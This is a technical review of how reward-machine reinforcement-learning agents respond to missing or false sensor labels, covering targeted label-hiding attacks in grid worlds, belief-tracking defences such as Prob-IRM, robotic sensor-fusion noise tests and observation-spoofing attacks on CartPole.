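Blinding noise slowed Symbol World agents in proportion to the number of readings lost, but by more than expected. Each lost reading added 3.7 steps for regular agents and 2.3 for agents trained with reward shaping. It should have added only one, because the detector repeats the instruction at every step in room 3.

This may be because the agents had little practice in this situation. In training, the machine accepted the instruction as soon as the agent entered room 3, so the agent never had to choose an action there while still waiting for an instruction. QRM used experience from other machine states to train the policy for that case, and the resulting policy may have sent the agent further into the room or back out of it. A wrong move adds two steps, including the one to undo it. That would nearly account for the 2.3 steps of the shaped agents, but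 not the 3.7 of the regular ones.

The shaped agents also failed in six of 50,000 Symbol World episodes with blinding noise of 10% or more, and the failure rewards show that all six ended at a wrong symbol. Deleting events cannot create a false instruction, so these agents presumably reached a symbol without having recorded any instruction. Nodari considers two explanations, a rare sequence of events that the agents had not learned to handle and an effect of the noise itself, but does not decide between them.

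A third puzzle is what a tested agent does after a false report that the task is over, which neither the thesis nor the companion paper explains. When a Symbol World agent stands among the symbols, its label might be {0, a, b, c}, and swapping a for A, "collected a", produces a label that moves the machine to its final state. By the published rules, this should happen to 3 in 52 corrupted labels in those rooms. If the agent stopped, some episodes should have timed out, and none did. If the false report counted as the real outcome, failures should have been more common than the formula for misread instructions predicts. Perhaps the test program used the environment's own signal to end the episode and kept the agent moving until then, but confirming this would require checking the code.

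## When removing chosen observations defeats the agent

Random blinding caused few failures in Cookie World and none among the regular agents in Symbol World, largely because the agents could usually get a lost report again. A fault or an attacker that removes the same report every time prevents the agent from recovering it. Nodari also tested this kind of blinding in his 2023 thesis, and in some cases the agents failed in every episode. The harm from blinding therefore depends on which reports disappear and whether the agent can get them again.

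### Hiding an event or a transition

The thesis tests two forms of targeted blinding. In the first, the attacker chooses an event and removes it from the labels, which requires access only to the labels. In the second, the attacker chooses a transition in the reward machine and removes the events that would trigger it. This also requires knowing the machine's current state, but it lets the attacker leave those events in place when they would have no effect.

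The removal lasted either for the whole episode or until the first unbroken run of the target ended. Another variant also covered only one run but began at a random occurrence of the target.

Nodari also tested agents trained with reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress during training. If $V(u)$ is the estimated value of machine state $u$, a move from $u$ to $u'$ earns an extra

$$\gamma V(u') - V(u)$$

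This leaves the best policy unchanged, but the agent gets feedback long before it reaches the goal.

The table shows what happened when the attacker hid one transition. The tampering rate is the share of labels that the attacker altered.

| Task and agents | Failures, hidden throughout | Tampering rate | Failures, first run hidden | Tampering rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie World, regular | 100% | 73.4% | 0% | 2.7% |
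| Cookie World, shaped | 100% | 93.0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Keys World, regular (one agent) | 100% | 63.9% | 66.4% | 0.19% |
| Keys World, shaped | 57.3% | 85.9% | 4.3% | 0.82% |
| Symbol World, regular | 11.6% | 73.2% | 0% | 0.62% |
| Symbol World, shaped | 11.5% | 76.9% | 0% | 0.61% |

### When pressing again stops helping

Cookie World is the clearest test of whether an agent can recover by repeating an action. The attacker hid the transition that follows a button press. When it hid only the first run of reports, every agent pressed the button again and still found the cookie. The tampering rate was 2.7%, or about one hidden label per episode.

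When the attacker hid every report, every agent failed. The machine never left $u_0$, "no cookie yet", so the agents kept returning to the button while a cookie lay in another room. The missing event gave the agent a wrong objective for the rest of the episode, as a false event usually does. Reward shaping made no difference, because no policy could get the detector's report past the attacker.

At a tampering rate of 73.4%, the attacker hid about 367 press reports in each 500-step episode. An agent that steps off the button and back on can produce a report at most every second step, so some agents must have pressed the button many times in a row. This is hard to reconcile with the test that hid only the first run, where that run lasted about one step. The thesis does not describe the agents' movements, so the exact behaviour behind the 100% remains unclear.

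### One lost report in Keys World

The regular Keys World agent failed in 66.4% of episodes when the attacker altered only 0.19% of its labels, or roughly one label per failed episode. The thesis doesn't name the hidden transition, but it may have been the agent picking up a key, because the detector stops reporting where the key came from once the agent leaves the room.

But the ten shaped agents used the same reward machine and failed in only 4.3% of episodes. For them, about one hidden label in 16 was fatal. Most of these agents must have found a way to continue, perhaps by going back into the room and triggering the report again. So whether one lost report is fatal depends not only on the machine but also on whether the policy leads the agent back to a place where it can get another.

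The 66.4% failure rate calls for caution, partly because it comes from a single agent. It was also exactly the same in all three tests where the hidden run began at random, even though those tests let some reports through, and in four tests that targeted every transition into a chosen state. When the hidden run had a 30% chance of starting at each occurrence, the tampering rate implies about 460 hidden labels in 1,000 episodes, assuming successful episodes took their usual 65 steps. That is fewer than the 664 failures, so some episodes seem to have failed without any hidden labels, even though the same agent never failed in the baseline test.

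Nodari calls these results promising despite their low statistical significance. The experiment needs to be repeated with more agents and a record of which labels the attacker hid before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

### One instruction in nine

In Symbol World, hiding one transition throughout the episode caused failures in about 11% of episodes. Each of the nine instructions has its own transition out of the starting state, so hiding one of them keeps the agent from learning its goal in only 1 episode in 9.

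Nodari suggests that the same reasoning applies to every type of blinding and explains why Symbol World agents also withstood the other attacks. But in his own results, regular agents failed 70.1% of the time and shaped agents 47.4% when the attacker hid the report of the agent's current room throughout the episode, which contradicts this.

The limit of one in nine holds only for an attacker who hides a single instruction. Every instruction label also contains event 3, "the agent is in room 3", and the machine does not recognise an instruction without it. Removing event 3 every time should therefore block all nine instructions, although Nodari did not test this. The limit also does not explain why random blinding did not harm regular agents. Random blinding could hide any of the nine instructions, but the detector kept repeating them until one got through.

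### Agents that stayed in the hallway

The 70.1% comes from the tests in which the attacker hid an event. Nodari concludes that the hidden event was the agent's current room when that room was empty. The room was almost certainly the hallway, where every episode starts, because his method preferred targets that appeared in the most episodes and then those that appeared earliest.

| Task and agents | Failures, hidden throughout | Failures, first run hidden |
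|---|---|---|
| Cookie World, regular | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| Cookie World, shaped | 20.5% | 0.5% |
| Keys World, regular (one agent) | 100% | 100% |
| Keys World, shaped | 95.2% | 0% |
| Symbol World, regular | 70.1% | 39.5% |
| Symbol World, shaped | 47.4% | 0% |

In Keys World, the attacker altered 100% of the regular agent's labels, even when it was supposed to hide only the first run of hallway labels. Nodari infers that the agent never left the hallway. The first run ends only when the agent walks out, so for a trapped agent, hiding the first run is the same as hiding every label. In Symbol World, the agent ran out of time in every failed episode, whereas the failures under hallucination noise all ended at a wrong symbol.

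A false machine state can't explain this. None of the three machines has a rule for the label {1}, which means only "the agent is in the hallway", or for the empty label that remains when the 1 is removed. In Nodari and Cerutti's diagrams, a machine stays in its current state when it has no rule for an input. The machine is therefore in the correct state at the start of an episode with or without the hallway report. If the policy used only the observation and the machine state, hiding the report should have changed nothing.

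The most likely explanation is that the labels also reached the policy directly. In the 2019 experiments by Toro Icarte and colleagues, the policy's inputs included the agent's current room and the status of every event the labelling function detects. Their 2021 paper lists the same inputs. Nodari used their tasks and copied their network settings so he could compare results, and he may well have kept their inputs too.

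If so, an empty label gave the network a combination of inputs that never occurred in training, where every label contained a room. Its choice of action could then be arbitrary, and if it rated walking into a wall highest, the agent would keep doing so. Random moves would occasionally move the agent away from the wall, but the next empty label could send it back.

The failure rates in Cookie World support this. Over 10,000 episodes, rates of exactly 80.00% and 70.00% suggest that eight of the ten agents always failed in one test and seven in the other, while the rest never did. The tampering rate in the first test was 88.87%. If eight agents spent whole episodes in the hallway, the other two must have spent about 44% of their steps there, which is plausible for a normal run. All ten agents had the same machine, so a split between agents points to their separately trained networks. (The thesis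 gives only averages, so this split is an inference.)

None of the shaped agents in Symbol World failed when the hiding began at the first step. When each hallway label had a 30%, 40% or 50% chance of starting the hiding, they failed in 7.4%, 4.7% and 2.4% of episodes, respectively. A lower chance means a later start on average, so later starts were more dangerous, contrary to Nodari's working assumption that earlier interference does more damage.

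This makes sense if the shaped agents could cross the hallway without labels on the way to the instruction, but often not on the way back. The tampering rate implies that the first crossing took about 4.3 steps. Suppose the second took equally long and trapped 47.4% of agents, the failure rate when the hiding lasted throughout. With a starting chance of $s$ per label, the hiding begins during the second crossing with probability

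$$(1-s)^{4.3}\,\big[1-(1-s)^{4.3}\big]$$

Multiplying this by 47.4% gives predicted failure rates of 8.0%, 4.7% and 2.3%, close to what Nodari observed. This calculation is not in the thesis. By the second crossing, the machine has correctly recorded the instruction, so these agents apparently had the correct instruction and still could not get out of the hallway.

It is unclear how the altered labels entered the software, because the thesis does not list the policy's inputs. It defines the policy in terms of the observation and the machine state, and Nodari and Cerutti describe the labelling function as the agent's only access to the high-level state of the environment. Neither statement rules out a direct connection between the labels and the policy. The test program may also have mishandled empty labels. Sending the altered label only to the machine in one test and only to the policy in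 another could help identify the cause.

A direct connection would also change part of the explanation for the random-noise results, because that explanation assumed that labels affected the agents only through the machine. The explanation of the failures would probably still hold. Random noise rarely blanks many labels in a row, so a stuck agent soon gets an intact label and moves on. Calculations based on the machine alone also matched the failure rates in Cookie World under blinding and Symbol World under hallucination.

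The cause of the slowdown is less certain. Wasting a step whenever the label is blank and waiting for a lost report would both add steps in proportion to $p/(1-p)$ at noise level $p$, so they would produce the same curve. Wasted steps in the hallway could explain why each lost instruction seemed to delay regular Symbol World agents by 3.7 steps instead of one. They would also fit the smaller delay for shaped agents, which were less easily trapped.

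### How to score a hidden report

Nodari ranks these attacks by the impact score also used for the random noise, $0.5\sqrt{F}/(T+0.5)$, where $F$ is the failure rate and $T$ is the tampering rate. The Cookie World agents that never received a button report had $F = 1$ and $T = 0.734$, which gives a score of about 0.41. The brief removals in Keys World scored 0.81, the highest value in the thesis, because they altered so few labels.

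The 0.5 comes from the assumption that altering 20% of labels gives the victim a 50% chance of detecting the attack. Squaring the score gives $F$ multiplied by $\big(0.5/(T+0.5)\big)^2$. If the second factor is the chance of escaping detection, it is 51% when 20% of labels are altered, as intended. Oddly, an attacker who altered every label would then still escape detection 11% of the time.

The chance of detection depends on both the number of altered labels and their contents. A victim that checked every label for a room would detect the first empty hallway label, but would never detect the removal of only B from {3, B}, however often it happened.

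The agent's failures also raise the tampering rate. In Symbol World, the targeted instruction appeared in only one episode in nine, yet the tampering rate was about 73%. Averaging the rates of individual episodes could not give a figure that high, so Nodari must have pooled the labels from all episodes. A failed episode there lasts 500 steps and a normal one about 19, so a few failures can supply most of the labels. Nodari argues that high tampering rates severely limit the practical use of hiding an event, but many of the altered labels came after the agent was already stuck, when the victim could have noticed the problem just by watching the agent.

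## Agents that recover from noisy observations

An agent might cope with bad labels if it had a better policy or trusted its machine state less. Nodari's 2023 thesis provides evidence on better policies, since he also trained ten agents per task with reward shaping. Other researchers have built agents that assign a probability to each possible machine state instead of committing to one.

### What reward shaping protects

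Under random noise, reward shaping made the agents faster but hardly more reliable. With 50% hallucination noise, shaped agents in Cookie World failed in 50.5% of episodes, compared with 54.8% for regular agents. Their successful runs took 37.2 steps, compared with 45.0 for regular agents. The table gives the results for all three tasks at 50% noise.

| Task and noise | Failure rate, regular | Failure rate, shaped | Steps to success, regular | Steps to success, shaped |
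|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie World, hallucination | 54.8% | 50.5% | 45.0 | 37.2 |
| Cookie World, blinding | 11.7% | 11.9% | 43.3 | 40.3 |
| Keys World, hallucination | 80.9% | 79.2% | 112.6 | 96.4 |
| Keys World, blinding | 59.1% | 63.6% | 110.2 | 96.0 |
| Symbol World, hallucination | 7.1% | 7.2% | 22.3 | 21.7 |
| Symbol World, blinding | 0% | 0.01% | 22.3 | 20.9 |

Without noise, regular and shaped agents both needed 35.8 steps in Cookie World. Hallucination noise delayed regular agents by 9.2 steps and shaped agents by 1.4. In Keys World, shaping cut the delay by about a third under both kinds of noise. The results for regular agents in Keys World come from a single agent, which is also why Nodari attributes the shaped agents' higher failure rate under blinding to chance.

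Shaping changes the agent's policy but not its reward machine, so a false label moves the machine to the same wrong state with or without shaping. Training with correct labels does little to prepare the shaped agent's policy for this error.

Shaped Cookie World agents failed slightly less often at all seven levels of hallucination noise. This may be a by-product of their speed, since a quicker agent receives fewer labels and so fewer false ones.

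The shaped agents are also an exception to the finding that both kinds of noise slow successful runs about equally. In Cookie World, blinding added an average of 4.5 steps to their successful runs, and hallucination added only 1.4. The difference may arise because the average includes runs in which a false cookie location happened to be right and saved a search, but few in which it was wrong. Regular agents get the same shortcuts, so something else must slow them down, perhaps wasted moves that shaping eliminates.

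Shaping helped Keys World agents more during training, when all ten shaped agents learned the task, compared with one of the ten regular agents. It also helped against some attacks that hid chosen reports, where the policy contributed to the problem. But shaping does little for an agent whose memory is false.

### What an alarm is worth

Parac and colleagues, in their October 2026 paper, change what the agent does with each sensor reading. Instead of recording an event as true or false, the agent works out how probable the event is, using Bayes' rule. If $\pi$ is the share of cases in which the event is present, the probability that an alarm is right is

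$$\Pr(\text{event} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi)}$$

In their office example, with coffee on two of 108 squares and a sensor that has 99% sensitivity and specificity, one visit to every square would produce these readings on average:

| | Alarm | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 squares with coffee | 1.98 | 0.02 |
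| 106 squares without coffee | 1.06 | 104.94 |

This gives the 65% probability of coffee after an alarm (1.98 of 3.04) and the 0.02% probability after a silent reading (0.02 of 104.96).

The same table shows that false alarms outnumber misses by 1.06 to 0.02, or 53 to 1. The sensor is equally likely to err on any square, but it can invent coffee on 106 squares and miss it on only two. In general, the ratio of false alarms to misses is

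$$\frac{(1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi)}{(1 - \text{sensitivity})\,\pi}$$

To make false alarms as rare as misses here, a designer would have to raise the specificity to about 99.98%. (The ratio and this figure follow from the example, but the paper does not give them.)

This adds to the difference that Nodari measured. He compared the two kinds of noise at equal rates, but when an event is rare, a sensor with equal sensitivity and specificity produces far more false events than missing ones. The reverse holds for an event that is nearly always present, because the sensor has few chances to report it falsely. A robot that heads for the coffee machine will spend more time there than one that moves at random, so Parac and colleagues estimate $\pi$ from how often each event occurs in the environment.

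### From events to machine states

The agent then has to turn these probabilities into a belief, which assigns a probability to each machine state. Let $b_t(u)$ be the probability at time $t$ that the machine should be in state $u$. The update considers every old state $u$ and every possible label $\sigma$, and adds up the probability of all combinations that lead to a new state $u'$:

$$b_{t+1}(u') = \sum_{u}\sum_{\sigma} b_t(u)\,\Pr(\sigma)\,\mathbf{1}[\delta_u(u,\sigma) = u']$$

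The last factor is 1 if the machine moves from $u$ to $u'$ on the label $\sigma$, and 0 otherwise. The agent computes $\Pr(\sigma)$ by multiplying the probabilities of the individual events, which assumes that the events are independent given the sensor readings.

In the coffee task, where $u_0$ means "no coffee yet" and $u_1$ means "coffee in hand", the belief develops as follows:

1. At the start, both the coffee sensor and the office sensor are silent. The probability of coffee is 0.02%, so the belief is 99.98% for $u_0$ and 0.02% for $u_1$.
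2. The robot steps left onto a square with a coffee machine, and the coffee sensor fires. The probability of coffee on this square is 65.13%.
3. The share of belief that stays in $u_0$ is $0.9998 \times (1 - 0.6513)$, or 34.86%. Nearly all the rest, 65.13%, is now in $u_1$, and 0.01% is in the success state in case the office is on the same square.

The policy receives these probabilities together with the robot's position. An agent that treated the alarm as certain would go straight to the office. With a 65% belief, the agent can learn to try the other coffee machine first if that is worth the extra steps. A second alarm there would raise the belief to about 88%.

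But the update also raises the belief when the robot stays where it is and the sensor fires again, although the robot has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues list this as a limitation. In their example, the belief rises from 65% to 88% and then to 96% over three alarms on one square.

Whether the second alarm really contains no new information depends on the sensor. If something about the square sets it off every time, the correct answer remains 65%. If each reading has its own independent chance of error, two alarms in a row are strong evidence. The table compares the update with the correct answers in both cases. (Only the two results of the update follow from the paper's formula. The other figures are separate calculations for the same sensor.)

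| Two readings on one square | Belief in coffee after the update | Correct if each error is independent | Correct if the square always gives the same reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, then alarm | 88% | 99.5% | 65% |
| Alarm, then silence | 65% | 1.9% | Cannot happen |

The second row matters more for an agent trying to recover from a false event. If errors are independent, one silent reading after a false alarm should return the probability of coffee on that square to its original 1.9%. The update leaves it at 65%, because the coffee machine has no rule for returning from $u_1$ to $u_0$. A false alarm therefore does less damage than in Nodari's agents, whose machines would record it as certain, but its effect persists after the silent reading.

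### Digging twice in the same place

Parac and colleagues took this update from *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) and its 2024 successor. The 2022 paper treats the true machine state as a hidden part of the world that the agent has to infer. It compares several ways to infer it, including two adapted mainly from research on robot motion planning. One is thresholding, which counts an event as true if its probability is at least 50%. The other is independent belief updating, the method described above.

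The paper tests both on the gold-mining robot, which loses 0.05 reward for each move, so digging everywhere would lose too much reward. In one version, the robot's estimates are somewhat wrong on every square. In the other, they are wrong only on one worthless square, where they give some chance of gold.

Thresholding worked well when errors were small, but failed as soon as an error moved the estimate for any square across 50%. Belief updating did poorly overall, because the robot kept digging in the same square to raise its belief that it had found gold. If a square has a 30% chance of gold, the robot's belief is 30% after one dig, 51% after two, and 97% after ten. In reality, either every dig there produces gold or none does, so the chance stays at 30%.

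A version that counted only the first dig in each square was much more robust. But this works only if the agent can recognise a square it has already tried, which is hard outside a small grid.

The Kitchen task shows how missing information can become a false belief. A robot has to make sure that three chores are done, and each has a one-in-three chance of being done already. The robot can't see into the kitchen from outside. At every step it waits there, the update treats the one-in-three chance as a fresh draw, so after $t$ steps its belief that the dishes have been clean at some point is

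$$1 - (2/3)^t$$

After ten steps the figure is 98%, although the robot has seen nothing and the correct figure is still one in three. In Li and colleagues' experiments, agents with this update often stayed in the entrance hall without ever entering the kitchen.

Thresholding failed in the opposite way in the Traffic Light task. The agent drives a car with a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the colour of the light when it reverses through the intersection. Green is more likely than red, so thresholding always records that the car did not run a red light. Li and colleagues found that these agents often reversed through red lights to save time.

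Their solution, temporal dependency modelling, trains a recurrent neural network to predict the machine state directly from the history of observations and actions, without first identifying individual events. The network can therefore learn that looking at the same square ten times gives no more information than looking once. Li and colleagues prove that, with a good enough predictor, this method can reproduce the correct probabilities in any partially observable task. Thresholding and independent belief updating can't always do so, even with the best possible detector.

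The predictors for the three larger tasks were trained on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour each. These tasks were Kitchen, Traffic Light and one in which a simulated robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour. Over eight runs per task, agents using the new method learned about as fast and performed about as well as agents that received the true labels. Recurrent agents without a reward machine made little progress.

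But the predictor has to learn from examples labeled with the true machine state. Parac and colleagues wanted a method that works without such labels, so they kept the simpler update. They report that its overconfidence had little practical effect in their experiments.

### Learning the machine from doubtful labels

Prob-IRM learns both the reward machine and the policy from noisy sensors. An earlier version, described in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), stored its estimates in a table, so it had to divide beliefs into a limited number of values and worked only in discrete worlds. The 2026 version uses neural networks and can handle continuous worlds.

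The method repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment and records the probability of each event at each step.
2. For each recorded episode, the program generates ten versions of what may have happened, deciding each event at random according to its probability.
3. ILASP, a program that infers logical rules from examples, looks for a small reward machine that agrees with most of these versions. Each example that the machine gets wrong costs a penalty, and a version that comes up rarely has a small one, so ILASP can dismiss it as noise.
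4. After each episode, the program compares the agent's final belief with the actual outcome. If they disagree too much on average, it learns a new machine and trains a new policy from scratch.

The policy does not train directly on the actual outcome, which is assumed to be certain. Its reward at each step is the rise in the agent's belief in success minus the rise in its belief in failure. Without discounting, these rewards add up to roughly the final belief in success minus the final belief in failure. False labels can therefore distort the training reward, and an agent could in principle earn reward by collecting false alarms. The comparison in step 4 offers some protection because it would show that the agent believed in successes that never happened.

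Parac and colleagues compared Prob-IRM with three other methods. ISA learns a reward machine but treats every label as correct. Recurrent PPO has no reward machine and uses a recurrent network for memory. The third method is given a correct, handcrafted reward machine and tracks a belief over its states, so its performance should show how well Prob-IRM could do if it learned the machine perfectly.

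The experiments used three tasks in the office and three in WaterWorld, with sensor confidence set to 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8. In the main tests, only the sensors for the events needed first were noisy. Each office experiment covered five sets of ten random maps, and each WaterWorld experiment covered five random starting arrangements.

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | Matched the handcrafted machine | Good at 1.0, much worse with noise | Never reached the goal consistently |
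| Coffee and mail, then office | Similar to the handcrafted machine | Good at 1.0, very poor with noise | Failed |
| Four locations in order | Succeeded at 1.0 and 0.9, weaker at 0.8 | Good at 1.0, did not converge with noise | Failed |
| Three colours in order | Succeeded at all levels | Good at 1.0, much worse with noise | Learned much more slowly |
| Three colours, partly in any order | Matched the handcrafted machine | Worse with noise | Slower, but succeeded |
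| Four colours in order | Succeeded at all levels | Failed even at 1.0 | Made no progress |

Prob-IRM generally took longer to train than the method with the handcrafted machine because it had to learn the machine first. Noise made the machine harder to learn. On the four-location task, ILASP took an average of 0.2% of the training time with perfect sensors and 27% at a confidence of 0.8. The weaker result at 0.8 on that task came from one particularly difficult set of maps.

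A confidence of 0.8 is a much milder condition than 20% noise in Nodari's experiments. It most likely means that an alarm has an 80% chance of being right. With two coffee machines on 108 squares, that takes a sensitivity and specificity of about 99.5%, so the sensor would produce one false alarm on about 213 squares without coffee. If 0.8 were instead the sensitivity and specificity, an alarm would have only a 7% chance of being right. (The paper describes the term in both ways and does not give these figures. The thresholding test described next fits only the first meaning.)

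### Does the belief itself help?

Prob-IRM's advantage over ISA could come from learning a better machine, from tracking a belief, or from both. A thresholding test provides some evidence. Parac and colleagues ran Prob-IRM on the coffee task with all the relevant sensors at 80% confidence, but replaced the belief with a fixed threshold for accepting an event.

The agents performed well with a threshold of 0.7 but learned nothing with a threshold of 0.9, because no alarm was ever more than 80% certain and they rejected every one. A threshold set too high thus has the same effect as blinding an agent completely. Even 0.7 would be too high for the sensor in the coffee example.

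Parac and colleagues conclude that thresholds are brittle and that using beliefs avoids having to choose one. But an agent with a threshold of 0.7 accepts every alarm, including the false ones, so it trusts its sensors as Nodari's agents do. It performed well, which suggests that much of Prob-IRM's advantage over ISA on this task came from learning a better machine rather than from tracking a belief. Parac and colleagues did not test a handcrafted machine that treated every label as true, which would have been a useful comparison.

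When all three relevant sensors (coffee, office and decorations) were noisy in the same task, Prob-IRM surprisingly did better than the method with the correct, handcrafted machine. Parac and colleagues explain that every step adds a small chance that the robot has already finished the task, and that these chances accumulate over an episode, much as the risk of a fatal label does. The program ends an episode when the belief in the final states reaches 50%, so it could end one before the robot had delivered anything. This belief grew more slowly with the machine that Prob-IRM learned.

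Silent sensors contribute to this only a little. In the coffee example, 500 silent readings would leave the robot with a belief of about 9% that it has coffee. Alarms contribute much more. At 80% confidence, a false coffee alarm followed by a false office alarm would give a belief in success of about $0.8 \times 0.8$, or 64%, which is enough to end the episode. A single false decoration alarm would put 80% of the belief in failure and end it at once. (These are calculations from the published rules, not measurements.)

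Therefore, although the handcrafted machine describes the task exactly, an agent with noisy sensors may be safer with one that is harder to push into a final state.

Longer tasks remain difficult. Parac and colleagues varied the number of locations the robot had to visit in order, with sensors at 80% confidence. Performance was high for up to three locations, began to fall at four and dropped drastically at five. They attribute this to a lack of error-free examples, since the chance of completing the task without a sensor error shrinks exponentially with the task's length. For instance, if each location is one of 108 squares, four such sensors would together produce a false alarm about once in 107 steps. An untrained agent that wanders for several hundred steps would almost never complete the task without a false alarm.

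### Unknown error rates and deliberate errors

The calculation for the coffee sensor works only if the agent knows how often the sensor errs. Suppose the designer believes that the sensitivity and specificity are 99%, but both have dropped to 95%. An alarm is now right only 26% of the time, while the agent still gives it 65%. The mistake has less effect on silent readings, which remain 99.9% reliable because coffee is so rare. (These figures are not from the paper.)

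Real error rates can be uneven, as the test with trained classifiers shows. Parac and colleagues measured each classifier by its F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are right with the share of events it detects and has a maximum of 1. The average was 0.95 for mail but only 0.59 for decorations, and scores varied between runs. Even so, Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than the handcrafted machine.

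An agent could try to learn the error rates as it goes. Parac and colleagues describe a method by Verginis and colleagues (2024) that keeps improving its estimate of the labelling function while it learns the task, and restarts learning if the estimate changes a lot. The method has to keep track of repeated visits to the same state, which makes it hard to use in a continuous environment.

Deliberate errors are a bigger problem, because an attacker can choose when they happen. A known error rate of 1% is an average over many readings, so an agent can't use it to judge the one reading that an attacker wants to change. An attacker can also change several sensors at once, which violates the assumption that sensor errors are independent.

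A single false coffee alarm would raise the agent's belief from almost zero to 65%, and three in a row would raise it to 96%. An attacker therefore needs more false alarms to convince an agent that tracks its beliefs.

Belief tracking offers much less protection against blinding. If an attacker suppresses the alarm when the robot reaches a coffee machine, the robot estimates only a 0.02% chance that there is coffee on that square. It is then almost certain of something false, whereas a single false alarm would only leave it in doubt. The robot can still get another alarm later if the attacker stops, but if the attacker hides every alarm, it will keep looking for coffee it already has, much like the Cookie World agents that kept returning to the button. When events are rare, belief tracking may therefore make hiding events a more effective attack than faking them, although neither Li and colleagues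 nor Parac and colleagues tested their agents against an attacker.

A better defence might be to compare the labels with another source of information. Li and colleagues prove that the detector's quality does not affect how well an ideal agent can do, because it could work everything out from its full history of observations and actions. This applies to Nodari's tasks, where the detector derives each label from observations that the noise left intact. An agent in the hallway that receives the label for room 0 could reject it by checking where it is.

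In a grid world, a few lines of code could catch every corrupted label this way. A physical robot would need a second detector to interpret the same camera images, and comparing the two would help only when they made different mistakes.

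## Whether the difference holds outside grid worlds

False events caused more failures than missing ones in all three of Nodari's grid worlds, but this doesn't hold everywhere. In one simulated robot task, blank observations did more harm than false ones in nearly every test. In a mechanical puzzle, a language model succeeded more often when some of its readings were wrong. None of these agents had a reward machine, so their results help show how much of Nodari's finding depends on having one.

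### Blank images and false images

Reichlin and colleagues published the closest robotic counterpart to Nodari's comparison in February 2026, as part of a test of ways to combine several sensors. In their two tasks, a simulated robot arm either grips an object and carries it to a goal (PickAndPlace) or pushes it so that it slides there (Slide). The arm receives colour images, depth images and a point cloud, which is a set of coloured points in three dimensions.

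The agents trained on correct observations. In testing, Reichlin and colleagues left the first observation of each run intact, then corrupted one sensor, or two at once, with a fixed probability at every step. In what they call "failure", the sensor's whole observation becomes zero, so a camera image turns black. In "hallucination", a normal observation from another run replaces the real one, so the image looks ordinary but shows the arm and the object in the wrong positions.

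The table gives the average scores when the noise struck one sensor with a probability of 50%. Higher scores are better.

| Method | How it combines the sensors | Slide, blank | Slide, false | PickAndPlace, blank | PickAndPlace, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearComb | Learned weighted sum | 4.58 | 5.78 | −1.65 | −1.28 |
| ConCat | Joins the features end to end | 3.49 | 5.57 | 0.44 | −1.84 |
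| CURL | Learns to match altered views of one moment | 5.68 | 7.58 | −1.56 | 0.69 |
| GMC | Learns to encode all sensors alike | 1.60 | 3.90 | −1.51 | −1.72 |
| α-MDF | Carries an estimate forward and corrects it | 2.10 | 4.06 | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| CORAL | Learns to reconstruct and match observations | 0.79 | 4.02 | −0.85 | −0.59 |
| MetricMM | Compares each sensor with a prediction | 9.12 | 8.58 | 2.03 | 1.85 |

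On Slide, the grid-world order is reversed. Across seven methods, six noise levels and either one or two corrupted sensors, blank observations gave the lower score in 78 of 84 comparisons. On PickAndPlace, false observations gave the lower score in 47 comparisons and blank ones in 36, with one tie. The methods also disagreed there. ConCat did worse with false observations in all 12 of its comparisons, and CURL in only one. (These counts come from the published scores. Reichlin and colleagues do not compare the two conditions themselves.)

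Many of the individual differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, and the 84 comparisons reuse the same trained agents, so they are not independent. The pattern on Slide is still consistent enough to take seriously, but the slight majority on PickAndPlace is not, especially since LinearComb and CORAL already scored below zero there at 10% noise and had little performance left to lose.

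The agents never received a black image in training, so their response to one could be arbitrary, which probably explains the result on Slide. The same problem probably trapped some of Nodari's agents in the hallway when their labels were empty. A false image at least resembles the training images, so the agent responds with an action that would make sense somewhere else. Most of these methods keep no lasting record, so the agent recovers at the next correct image.

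However, memory does not explain the PickAndPlace results. False observations were worse than missing ones in nearly every comparison, both for ConCat, which keeps only the last three frames, and for α-MDF, which carries an estimate forward. Perhaps gripping an object requires knowing its position more precisely than pushing one does, but the published scores can't confirm that.

A black image is also a poor match for a partly blinded label, because such a label can look normal. The visual equivalent would be a normal image with the object edited out, which Reichlin and colleagues did not try. Their scores depend on the distances between arm, object and goal, so unlike Nodari's two measures, they can't distinguish a slow success from a failure.

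The score depended heavily on which sensor went blank. On Slide, LinearComb scored −2.94 when the colour camera was blank at practically every step, but 9.27 when only the point cloud was. The agents had evidently learned not to rely on the point cloud, much as a reward machine is unaffected by missing events that appear in none of its rules.

MetricMM, the method that Reichlin and colleagues propose, largely removed the difference when only one sensor was wrong. It converts each observation into a point $z_t^i$ in a space where the distance between two points reflects how many actions separate the situations. From its previous estimate and the agent's last action, it predicts the current point $\hat z_t$. It then averages the sensors, giving each one the weight

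$$w_i = \frac{1}{\lVert z_t^i - \hat z_t \rVert + \delta}$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose two sensors land at a distance of 0.1 from the prediction and a corrupted one at a distance of 5. Their weights are about 10, 10 and 0.2, so the corrupted sensor contributes 1% of the estimate.

With one of the three sensors corrupted at 99% of steps on Slide, MetricMM scored 8.46 with blank observations and 8.48 with false ones. With two sensors corrupted that often, it scored −0.23 with blank observations and 3.32 with false ones. The method never has to learn what noise looks like, but it assumes that a false observation will be far from the prediction.

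### False observations that fit the agent's actions

An attacker can break that assumption by making the false observations consistent with one another and with the agent's actions. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this in tasks such as CartPole, where an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright.

If the pole leans left and the attacker mirrors the observation, the pole appears to lean right. The agent then pushes the cart right, which would straighten a pole leaning right but makes the real one fall further left. If the attacker mirrors the next observation too, the agent observes the pole falling further right after a push that should have straightened it. An agent that has a model of how poles move can detect that something is wrong.

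A more careful attacker mirrors only the first observation, then simulates how the imaginary pole would respond to the agent's real actions and sends the agent the results. The agent observes a pole that it is balancing well while the real pole falls over.

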